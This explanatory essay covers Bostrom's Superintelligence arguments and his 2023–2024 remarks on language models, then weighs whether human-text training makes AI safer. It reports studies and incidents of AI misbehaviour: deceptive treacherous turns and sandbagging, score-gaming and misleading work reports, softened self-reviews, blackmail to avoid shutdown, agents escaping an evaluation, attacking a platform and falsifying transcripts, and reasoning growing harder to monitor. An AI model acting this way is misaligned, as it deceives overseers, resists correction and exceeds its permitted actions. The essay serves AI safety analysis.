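# Nick Bostrom on language models as a path to superintelligence, 2023–2024

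## What Superintelligence argued in 2014 about paths, minds and goals

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when he was a professor at the University of Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded. He argued in the book that machine minds would probably be alien to us, and that a sufficiently capable one with the wrong goal could drive humanity extinct.

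Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody had built anything close to one in 2014. The AI systems that have advanced furthest since then are mostly language models. These are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal settings. Developers first train them to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text (pretraining), then usually train them further to act as assistants or agents. This further training often uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.

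In interviews in 2023 and 2024, Bostrom remarked on how human-like language models had turned out to be, and some critics have charged that his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, aged badly. Assessing his remarks or the criticism requires knowing what the book claimed.

### Five paths

Bostrom did not profess to know how people would get to superintelligence. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, a site that publishes essays by academics, he described several routes:

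- Brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") AI. Programmers work out enough of the brain's computational principles to reuse them in software, and ignore the messy biology.
- Mathematical AI. Programmers take little or nothing from the brain and work from first principles.
- Brute force. Developers lean on raw computing power, for instance by running genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate programs and keep the best over many generations.
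- Whole brain emulation. Technicians preserve a particular human brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct the network of neurons and run it on a computer.
- Human cognitive enhancement. People first make themselves smarter and wiser, through genetic engineering and better institutions, and only then build the machines.

Bostrom ranked the machine routes mainly by how much their builders would have to understand. He preferred the mathematical path to the neuromorphic one because its programmers would probably need a deep understanding of how their own system worked, much as working out exam answers yourself takes more understanding than copying a classmate's. Ideally, they could prove theorems about how the system would behave as it grew more intelligent. He called brute force undesirable because, like the neuromorphic path, it could succeed without that understanding, since enough hardware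 can partly substitute for insight. His cautionary example was AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent that would be superintelligent if anyone could supply the physically impossible amount of computing power it needs. He wrote that, as best anyone can tell, AIXI would destroy the world.

Bostrom called human enhancement "perhaps the most attractive" route. He granted that smarter humans would build superintelligence sooner, but he thought it worth having more competent people in charge when it arrived. He did not clearly rank brain emulation against the other routes. A perfect copy might keep the original person's beliefs and desires, but he expected cruder technology to produce a distorted, only partly human mind first. He expected emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier.

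Resemblance to humans therefore had little effect on the 2014 ranking. A network that developers train with enormous computing power and cannot fully explain would rank poorly on the test of understanding. None of the routes involves learning from human writing. The book does discuss machines that acquire most of their content by learning, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, but Bostrom did not present fluent language as an early stage of AI. In the opening chapter, he reports a common view that fully human-level language understanding is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general human-level intelligence. On this view, anyone who achieved it would already have a general AI or be very close to one.

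### "Extremely alien"

The passage that later readers quote most often comes at the end of the book's discussion of artificial intelligence as a path (p. 35 in the 2016 paperback, p. 29 in the first edition). Bostrom writes there that an AI need not much resemble a human mind and that most AIs will likely be "extremely alien". He expects them to have cognitive architectures very different from those of biological minds and, in their early stages, an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Their goals could also diverge radically from ours, because love, hate and pride are complex adaptations that engineers would need "deliberate expensive effort" to recreate. He sees this as both a problem and an opportunity.

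These claims are separate because a machine could have a strange architecture and familiar goals, or talk like a person without sharing any human goals.

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper from which Bostrom developed the book's chapter on motivation, describes the picture behind the passage at more length. He asks the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem very different, but they are close together in that space because their brains are nearly identical. An intelligent extraterrestrial would be further away, but it might well care about food, injury or offspring because it evolved, whereas an AI need not care about any of these.

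In the book, Bostrom allowed for one possible exception, a digital mind made directly from a human template, such as a high-fidelity brain emulation. It might inherit the template's motives and keep some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence, though he cautioned that uploading or later modification could corrupt them. He assumed that giving a "generic AI" human-like traits would take extra work, and his later remarks about language models bear most directly on this assumption.

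### The argument for catastrophe

An alien mind need not be dangerous, and Bostrom's argument that it could be begins with the orthogonality thesis. This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This definition lets him avoid an old dispute in moral philosophy about whether a fully rational being would grasp what is right and act on it, because a system could lack that sort of rationality and still plan superbly. The 2012 paper uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom allows a few exceptions: a very dim system may be unable to hold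 a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom cautions in a footnote to his paper that the thesis concerns what is possible, not how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that simple goals are easier to install than human ones. This premise depends more than the others on how people actually build AI. A programmer can easily write code that checks how many digits of pi a computer has calculated, but would find it much harder to write code that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. A team in a hurry to get its AI working would choose the easier kind of goal, so without special effort the first superintelligence might end up with some "random or reductionistic final goal".

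Bostrom then argues that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, which he calls instrumental convergence. He discusses five: preserving themselves, keeping their final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving their technology, and acquiring resources. An agent needs no animal-like instinct to seek these. One that wants to calculate pi has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or editing its goal, because it predicts that fewer digits would then exist. Bostrom qualifies the claim about resources, since an agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks the technology to gather them easily or faces rivals of similar power.

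In a weak system these tendencies would not matter much. The argument also depends on the first superintelligence gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future as it liked. He had in mind a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves its own design and might go from modest abilities to radical superintelligence in a short time. He thought a single project would probably gain such a lead if this takeoff was fast or medium. A slower takeoff makes this less likely because competitors have more time to keep up.

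Bostrom argued that the tests developers would presumably run before releasing such a system could miss what he called the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, ever more convincingly as it grows smarter, and pursues its own goal once humans can no longer stop it. Like a friendly AI, an unfriendly one that understands its situation behaves well in a sandbox (a closed test environment), but it does so because it wants its developers to let it out. If both are about equally likely to pass, the testers learn almost nothing from a pass about which one they have.

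Bostrom adds some variants of the treacherous turn. An AI might fail hard tests on purpose to hide its progress. It might accept its own shutdown and leave the engineers with a reassuring but false diagnosis, if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. The turn can also begin without deception. An AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy would start by being helpful and earning money, because that does serve the goal, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom argues that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", so society learns the wrong lesson from self-driving cars that crash less as they improve.

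The treacherous turn depends on an AI becoming good at concealment before it makes a clumsy attempt that somebody notices. If its abilities rise gradually, developers are more likely to catch such an attempt.

### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), Bostrom devised the thought experiment to expose flaws in the common picture of superintelligence as an especially clever math nerd.

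The orthogonality thesis implies that growing smarter gives the AI no reason to find paperclips pointless. Instrumental convergence implies that it has reasons to acquire metal, energy and computers, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Humans could threaten its plans, and it could also use their atoms. While the AI is weak, it does best by running the factory well and keeping its owners content, so they see rising output and no trouble. If it then gains a decisive lead, it converts the Earth into paperclips, then as much of the universe as it can reach.

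It is natural to reply that the owners should have asked for a fixed number. The reason this fails is clearest for an expected-utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always picks the action with the best average outcome by a fixed measure of value. In symbols, it chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

where $w$ ranges over the ways the world might turn out, $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability of each one given the action, and $U(w)$ is its value to the agent. Suppose $U$ is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 if not. Expected utility is then just the probability of having reached a million. After the millionth paperclip the AI might put that probability at 0.999999, since it could have miscounted or have a false memory. Stopping leaves the number where it is. Another recount, or a larger computer to look for mistakes, nudges it up a little,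 and nothing in $U$ registers the cost to anyone else. So the AI continues.

Bostrom argues that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips would still build too much, but the excess would be counting equipment instead of paperclips. He also considers an agent that accepts the first plan with a 95% chance of success, and objects that the first such plan it thinks of might be an all-out effort.

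This is a strong argument about a particular kind of agent. Bostrom himself notes that nobody could build a perfect expected-utility maximizer, because the calculations are intractable, and he exempts AIs with a special kind of motivation system or with goals that penalize large side effects. The example doesn't show whether a network trained on text would behave anything like the ideal agent. Bostrom was also more tentative about the case than its reputation suggests. He called catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", acknowledged loose ends in the reasoning, and wrote in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", though he added that he thought the alternative views in the literature were substantially worse.

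### Understanding what we meant, and caring about it

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent paperclip maker could know its owners didn't want what it was doing and do it anyway. His chapter on failure gives examples of goals that an AI satisfies in ways nobody intended. An AI told to make us smile paralyzes our facial muscles into a grin, and one told to make us happy implants electrodes in our pleasure centers. An AI that seeks to maximize its own reward signal seizes control of the signal, then gathers resources to protect it. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," Bostrom writes of the happiness example, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It would care about their intentions only as a means, for example to pretend to share them until it was too strong for anyone to switch off or correct.

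He made the same point about people when Fitch interviewed him about the book in *Letter from Utopia*. He complained that the word "empathy" covers both understanding other people's minds and caring what happens in them. Psychopaths are often good at the first and use it to manipulate people. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand people's minds too, but presumably it wouldn't care what happened in them unless its designers managed to make it care.

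The book's twelfth chapter, "Acquiring values", discusses how to give an AI a human value as its goal. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to promote happiness. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," Bostrom observes. Defining happiness through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human nature, leaves the same difficulty, because the programmer must ultimately express everything in mathematical operations and the contents of memory. He saw the same obstacle for justice, freedom and ecological balance.

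The chapter therefore surveys ways for an AI to acquire values without anyone writing them in by hand, including evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning and what Bostrom calls value learning. In value learning, the programmers give the AI the goal of serving values they have not spelled out, and it uses its growing intelligence to work out what those values are. In a related proposal, the AI aims to do what we would have asked of it if we had been equally intelligent. When in doubt, it makes an educated guess or shuts down in a controlled way. *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review in Pacific Standard, points out that we would have to take the machine's word that it had judged our wishes correctly.

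Later disputes about the book are often about how these two discussions fit together. Bostrom said outright that a finished superintelligence might understand us perfectly well, so some readers are wrong to say he predicted that it would misunderstand us. They cite language models as a refutation because the models handle a word like "happiness" about as flexibly as people do. Bostrom does seem to have assumed that programmers must fix the goal before the machine has any usable grasp of what they mean by it. Pretraining changes that order. A language model picks up the concept of happiness from human writing before anyone trains it to act on a goal, so developers no longer have to define the word in code, though they still have to get the system to adopt happiness as a goal.

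## What Bostrom said about language models in 2023 and 2024

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* in March 2024, and the book prompted most of the interviews he gave that year. In it, he supposes that people have built superintelligence and avoided disaster, and asks what would then give a human life purpose.

Bostrom mostly mentioned language models in passing in these conversations. Taken together, his remarks only partly support the conclusion that he now sees such models as a more favorable path to superintelligence. He clearly said that the models resemble people. He also described progress as gradual, though in a narrower sense than the word suggests. His comments on whether people can tell what the models are doing and why are mostly warnings. At most, he implied that this path is safer than the alternatives.

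### Glimpses and pep talks

The New York Times interview *What if A.I. Sentience Is a Question of Degree?* is from 12 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The interviewer asked Bostrom whether he agreed that chatbots were just regurgitating their inputs. He replied that this didn't do them justice, since language models "exhibit glimpses of creativity, insight and understanding" and may show the rudiments of reasoning. He thought their variants might soon conceive of themselves as persisting through time, reflect on their desires and form relationships with humans.

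Bostrom discussed sentience and what people might owe to AI systems that might be sentient. He regards sentience as a matter of degree and thought some AI assistants were plausible candidates for a little of it. Al-Sibai highlighted this view in *Nick Bostrom Says AI Chatbots May Have Some Degree of Sentience*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The interviewer then asked about danger, citing an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers warned of "profound risks". Bostrom said that he had long expected existential risks from the transition to superintelligence and that this "hasn't changed", but he now expected the transition sooner. By existential risk he means extinction, or getting permanently stuck in a radically worse future than we could have had.

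He was more specific a year later in *Philosophy and AI*, an episode of The Jeff Bullas Show podcast available as a rough transcript. An earthquake alert in New York interrupted the recording, which probably dates it to 5 April 2024. When Bullas remarked that nobody yet knows how the human mind works, Bostrom answered that artificial neural networks offer a new way to look at it. He said that chatbots sometimes do better at a task if the user encourages them, "almost like a pep talk", and that "they seem to try harder". He found this resemblance to people "quite striking" and said that nobody would have expected such behaviour in the days of good old-fashioned AI, when programmers wrote the rules by hand.

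Bostrom thought this probably reflected "deeper shared structures" between the brain and large transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. He had in mind the way both generalize, develop intuitions and see patterns in data. He allowed that it could be a coincidence, but he did not attribute it to the human text that the models learn from. He added that the machines still lacked some elements of human thinking.

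That explanation limits what his remark implies about safety. A network could learn much as a brain does and still pursue something no human wants. The pep talk doesn't show what goals a model has, and goals were part of what he had expected in 2014 to be "extremely alien." If anything, Bostrom's explanation puts language models closer to brain-inspired AI, which he had ranked below the mathematical route.

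The same observation came up on Modern Wisdom, Chris Williamson's podcast, in episode 803 (29 June 2024). Recall's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* (2024), a machine-written summary of the episode, has a chapter on the biggest surprises in AI development that starts at 1:13:40. It lists first that AI models show human-like quirks and psychological flaws, and second that progress has depended closely on how much computing power developers apply. Because the summary is machine-written, it is decent evidence of which topics came up but poor evidence of Bostrom's wording or emphasis. I see no reason to doubt it on the quirks, since that part fits what he had told Bullas.

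### How well people understand the systems

Florence Read interviewed Bostrom for the British site UnHerd in November 2023. She asked whether the way to stop an AI from going bad on its own was to build an ethical code into it. He agreed, or at least thought that developers need some way to steer it. He said the hard part is working out whether a steering method would keep working once the system became smarter than its makers. By then people might no longer understand "what it is doing or why it is doing it". The method would still have to work, and he said "we might need to get that right on the first try".

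He was cautious about existing systems too. He told The New York Times that people definitely can't take what current AI systems say at face value. He was thinking of consciousness, and he asked developers not to train models to deny that they are conscious, because this would make it harder for researchers to find out whether they are. The warning about face value seems to apply just as well to a model's account of its own motives, though he didn't extend it that far in the interview. A chatbot's explanation of itself may be wrong even when its fluent English makes it seem open.

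In 2024 Bostrom told WIRED that he still felt "very in the dark". According to Recall, he also stressed early in the Modern Wisdom conversation how ignorant people are about key aspects of AI and how it works.

### Gradual up to what point?

Bullas asked whether Bostrom had foreseen the public embracing AI so quickly, given that, by Bullas's figure, 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT in about seven weeks. Bostrom replied by separating two questions about timing. One is how far away human-level AI is. The other is how long it would take to get from there to radical superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff. In The Jeff Bullas Show he gave rough durations for the takeoff:

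- Fast: anything from hours to weeks, or maybe a few months.
- Intermediate: some months to a few years.
- Slow: decades.

He had thought a slow takeoff less likely when he wrote *Superintelligence*, and he still did. He expected a fast or intermediate one.

His picture of the period before the takeoff had changed. He said that in 2014 it wasn't obvious how much AI would change the world before it reached human level. One could imagine AI being useful for almost nothing until some lab stumbled on a key insight and developed a superintelligence internally, with little effect on anyone outside. By 2024 it looked as though important applications would come first. He expected more of them, unless an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) arrived within the next few years.

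He thought this could affect how things turn out, mainly because it makes people notice that AI is coming. In 2014 most people had treated human-level AI as science fiction, but policymakers had begun to pay attention over the couple of years before the recording. He mentioned a big conference he had attended in Brussels the day before, statements from the White House, and the AI summit that Britain had hosted.

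The gradual stage is mostly the one leading up to human-level AI. The argument for catastrophe in *Superintelligence* depends more on the next stage, when one project might gain a decisive lead. Bostrom's forecast for that stage had barely changed. An intermediate takeoff could last a few years, which many people would call gradual, or only months.

Bostrom did not expect progress to be smooth, even before AI reached human level. When Read asked how close AI was to escaping human control, he said that no obvious barrier would necessarily stop systems from getting there "next year or the year after", though he didn't call this the most likely scenario. He said developers had found that scaling up from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, unlocked new abilities, and nobody knew what the next step would bring. He also described "grokking", in which a network improves slowly by memorizing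 more and more instances of a problem, then picks up the underlying principle and improves sharply.

Recall's summary of Modern Wisdom, again under the heading of surprises, includes the claim that a gradual takeoff allows more political and public influence over how governments regulate AI. Bostrom seems likely to have been repeating the point he had made to Bullas less than three months earlier, about useful and visible AI arriving before the takeoff. Taken literally, the claim could instead mean that he had come to expect a slow rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. But in the same chapter he advises caution in the final stages of building a true superintelligence, so that there is time to coordinate and reduce the risks. That advice would make little sense if he thought those stages would be slow anyway.

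### Safer than what?

The closest Bostrom came to crediting language models with a safety advantage was a brief aside late in the Bullas interview. Bullas had asked for his thoughts on communication and AI. Bostrom said it was striking that the leading AI systems talk to us, and that people write to them in plain English instead of typing into a programming console. This put some of the issues around alignment in a new light, he thought, and there might be "new affordances" in being able to state goals and instructions in ordinary language. (The transcript of The Jeff Bullas Show prints the remark under the host's name, because the speaker labels swap about an hour in. It is clearly Bostrom's, since it answers a question that Bullas had just finished asking.)

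The remark bears directly on a difficulty he raised in 2014, that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. But he hedged it with "might" and moved straight on to automated translation, cheaper film-making and the enormous opportunities for propaganda. He also didn't claim that a system that understands an instruction will be motivated to carry it out, and the difference between the two was central to his 2014 argument.

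In the Modern Wisdom episode, from about 1:21, Bostrom discussed language models as a possible foundation for superintelligence. According to Recall, he was impressed by their strong general capabilities and thought they might need additions, such as an external memory or an agent loop, in which a model repeatedly acts, looks at the result and chooses its next action. This is a prediction about which route developers will take, and someone could make it while thinking the route is a terrible one.

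Bostrom explicitly compared paths in the UnHerd interview, but the alternatives were other technologies, not other kinds of AI. When Read asked about the best case, Bostrom said that the upsides were enormous and that it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI. He said he had begun to worry about a "permafrost" in which AI became so stigmatized that it was in effect permanently banned, though he still considered this unlikely. He also thought people should be slightly more worried about AI than they were, since it is "more dangerous than most people have realised".

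He then argued for getting AI before radical advances in biotechnology or nanotechnology. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. If it comes first and goes well, he thought, superintelligence would handle the risks from the other two. Write $b$ and $n$ for the chances of surviving biotechnology and nanotechnology, $a$ for the chance of surviving AI if it comes last, and $a'$ for the chance if it comes first. AI first is the better order when

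$$a' > b \cdot n \cdot a$$

Suppose, for illustration, that biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk. Then the chance of surviving both is $b \cdot n = 0.81$, and building AI first gives better odds of survival unless its earlier arrival cuts the chance of surviving AI by 19% or more. Bostrom acknowledged this complication when he said that people need time to prepare for AI. The argument supports building AI before those other technologies, whether the AI learned from human text or from something else.

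Any argument that he implied the fourth claim would have to rest on politics. He evidently thought it useful that the public and policymakers could see AI coming, and in that respect the present situation is better than one in which a superintelligence emerges from one lab without warning. That seems a fair reading of what he told Bullas, but the advantage comes from AI being visible, and any kind of AI with popular products would have it. Bostrom also saw a drawback, because the same surge of attention had made him start to worry about a permanent ban.

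His other interviews from 2024 add little on this question. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia*, released on 25 August 2024, the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked him to assume that AI "doesn't go horribly wrong" and stays reasonably under human control, so it is unsurprising that Bostrom did not discuss safer and more dangerous paths. Greenberg did ask whether humanity could reach utopia without superintelligent AI. Bostrom said that in principle humanity could get most of the way by writing separate software for every task, but that building one AI able to learn them all seemed a lot easier; he did not compare the safety of the two approaches.

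BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom* was mostly about economic growth and unemployment. The Trajectory's *AGI That Saves Room for Us* (26 July 2024) opened a series on what sort of AI would be a worthy successor to humanity. An AI-generated abstract of O'Connor's *How To Prevent AI Catastrophe* (2024) mentions alignment, governance and sentience but not language models. Harris's *AI Utopia* (2024) lists the failure of alignment and the failure to make progress as twin concerns, and includes the question of why smart people don't see the risk. Summify's machine summary of that conversation, also titled *AI Utopia*, describes Bostrom as mystified that they don't see it, which suggests he was still worried.

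Two conversations are more likely to contain a direct statement. Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?*, an interview by Michael Shermer, includes "LLMs, ChatGPT, and beyond" among its topics. *Life in an AI Utopia* (Wright, 2024), recorded on 11 July, includes a segment of nearly eight minutes titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" The title is Wright's question and doesn't indicate Bostrom's answer.

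## Does training on human text make an AI safer?

The four-premise argument below is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for Bostrom's scattered remarks about human-like models to justify optimism. Bostrom does not formulate it this way himself.

1. Concepts. Learning to predict human text gives a model human concepts, such as happiness, fairness and harm.
2. Legibility. Those concepts let people tell what the model is doing and why, especially when it reasons in writing.
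3. Motives. The same training also gives the model roughly human motives.
4. Durability. All of this survives reinforcement learning and further growth in ability.

Legibility and decent motives would each help without the other. People who can read a system's plans have a chance to stop a bad one, and a system with good motives would make fewer bad plans. But developers keep training models after pretraining, so both traits help only if they survive that later training.

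The evidence for concepts is strong. Legibility has been useful but seems to be declining in the newest models. Human text supplies bad motives as well as good ones. Durability has the weakest support, which is a serious problem because the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Two cases from 2023

In 2023 programmers began to build agents by calling a language model repeatedly and feeding its output back to it. Brandes (2023), in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, thought that chaining calls to a model about as capable as GPT-4 might be enough to get close to human level. Each call is opaque, but the calls communicate in plain English, so a plan to hoard resources or hide a goal should appear in the text. To hide such a plan, the model would have to form it within a single call, then write innocent-looking text that a later call would decode and act on.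 Brandes saw nothing in training a model purely to predict text that would reward this skill.

He also expected training on prediction to do less to push models past human ability. A program that learns chess by imitating human games ends up weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing to win and whose training did not depend on how well humans play.

Brandes still thought this path posed significant dangers. He predicted that agents would perform better if developers trained the underlying model to communicate well with its future selves. He worried that such training would reward agent-like behavior, and suggested campaigning against it. A commenter later wrote beneath the essay that it was somewhat wrong about agency, because people deliberately built structures around language models to turn them into agents.

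The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a bolder case the same year, in an essay for a contest on AI risk. They discussed "language agents", which combine a language model with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in English. Developers of older systems had to express a goal as a mathematical reward, and often got it wrong. In one boat-racing game, the reward for hitting targets taught an AI to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A language agent's owner can just write "Try to win the race", and anyone can open the files to see what the agent is planning.

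They quantify the benefit, starting from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI if somebody builds human-level AI. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed in permanently disempowering humanity, and that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

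$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then supposed that language agents cut the first and third numbers by a factor of ten and halve the second.

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05\%$$

Milder cuts of a half, a quarter and a half give a risk of 1.9%. These figures were meant as illustrations, but the lower one is still hard to accept. All three cuts rely heavily on the assumption that the English files govern what the agent pursues. If that is false, the cuts mostly fail together and the risk returns to roughly 10%. Someone who gives the assumption a 20% chance of being false should put the risk at about 2%, forty times the lower figure.

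Neither case depends much on human motives. Brandes thought that a pure predictor would know what it means to care but would not actually care.

### A hospital waiting list

Few people now dispute that language models have human concepts. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-likeness in AI safety*, explained why this might matter for motives too. Critics often compare AI training to natural selection, which shaped animals to spread their genes and got creatures that care about other things. Those animals had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a goal. A language model does have a concept of goodness, so training has something to attach a motive to. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but was speaking for himself.)

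The objection is that an AI can have a concept without acting on it. The book already drew this distinction between understanding and caring. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list for operations.

A literal optimizer, whose goal is a small number in a database, deletes names. Somebody would probably notice within days.

A model that understands that the hospital wants to treat patients, and adopts that goal, fills cancelled slots, removes duplicate entries and asks a doctor before changing anyone's priority. It might report that the waiting list can't get much shorter without another surgeon.

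Another model might understand the intent equally well, but have been trained on thousands of office tasks, with a high score whenever the target number fell and the final report read well. It might move patients to a separate list called "awaiting review", or write to everyone with a short deadline and drop those who don't reply. Its report would be reassuring. It wouldn't just delete names, because it understands people well enough to predict that they would object.

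The last two models would give the same answer if someone asked what the hospital wanted. Both grasp human concepts, so that can't be what makes one of them safe. This ability spares programmers from defining "treated" in code, but it also makes the score-chasing model harder to catch than the literal optimizer.

Behavior like this already occurs. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AIs that write up their work so persuasively that reviewers believe the AIs have accomplished something when they haven't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. When the AIs launched their own reviewers, they sometimes worded the instructions in ways that led to softer reviews.

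### Can people read what a model is thinking?

Critics of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini objected in 2023 that English text inside an agent may not mean what it appears to mean, and that a capable model could manipulate the loop around it. The two philosophers had already argued that nobody tells the model its answers are steering an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term plot in files that people can read. Their argument is weaker now, because a prompt that lists several failed attempts at a problem makes it fairly obvious that a loop is running, and developers now train models directly on work as agents.

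In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues put hints into prompts and found that two early models argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and the result did not worry them much.

Brandes's argument relied on the difficulty of doing much thinking within a single call, but more recent evidence suggests that this is getting easier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes growing concern at Anthropic that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's written reasoning, because more of the thinking takes place inside the network. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither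 result shows a model hiding anything.

A model's written reasoning can also drift from ordinary English. Carlsmith showed his audience a passage in which an OpenAI model considers whether to cheat on a task. Clear remarks about the risk of getting caught alternate with strings of words like "disclaim marinade". He thought it reasonable to see an alien mind in the passage, though he was unsure what to conclude from it.

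The best recent case for legibility comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. Investigators could use them to work out why agents had joined the attack and to see that they recognized it was outside their assigned task. This would have been very hard to learn from the agents' actions alone.

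However, there was far too much to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The attackers had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. People could still learn a lot from the written reasoning afterward, but it had not stopped an attack that lasted several days.

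### Human motives include bad ones

Some evidence suggests that today's models have picked up decent values. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection and those of a median human, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. Hubinger works on alignment at Anthropic, and he is giving his judgment rather than reporting a measurement.

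But people also write about blackmail, revenge and murderous robots. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, a model assigned to serve American interests learns from company emails that an employee is having an affair and is about to wipe it. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would stop them from pursuing their assigned goal. This reasoning closely follows Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence, and it came from models trained on human text.

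Kutasov and colleagues think the model was mostly behaving as AIs do in science fiction, rather than working this out afresh. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it gave the model little guidance for acting as an agent, and they think the model treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related sabotage test, misbehavior was considerably more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the model did get its motive from pretraining, but it was the motive of a fictional AI rather than a decent person.

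The same mechanism allowed the researchers to improve the model. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and compared several kinds of extra training:

- With no extra training, the rate was 22%.
- About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining a very similar temptation cut it only to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set to about 1%.
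- Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked as well as that larger set, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

The last result is the most impressive, because advising a person looks very different from being an agent under threat. The content of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results support the premise that human-style text can give a model better motives if somebody chooses the text carefully, which is weaker than the original premise.

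Human motives also might not be enough to make an AI safe. Carlsmith pointed out that few people would trust a human with unlimited power over the world. An AI with a human-like character might also react badly to being retrained and shut down in ways that would be wrong to impose on a person. He also doubted that alien motives guarantee disaster, since image classifiers make mistakes no human would make and still work reasonably well on new pictures. In his view, the important question is whether an AI follows instructions safely and lets people correct it, which it could do without human-like motives or fail to do with them.

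### Reinforcement learning and growth in ability

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their improvements would last through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution. The benefits persisted, but the reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model harmless, so it had the same aim as the documents. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its score on tasks that reward doing so, which is how the waiting-list model goes wrong.

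OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less favorable results. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled them. In more varied conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and all three copies scored about the same on tests of agents.

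The blackmail test was an exception. In it, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, as the Anthropic result would suggest. Reinforcement learning mostly overrode whatever the models had learned from the stories, but it did not simply corrupt them, since most conversation scores improved during it. The documents differed from Anthropic's, which may explain part of the contrast, but OpenAI's experiment is closer to the conditions under which the durability premise has to hold.

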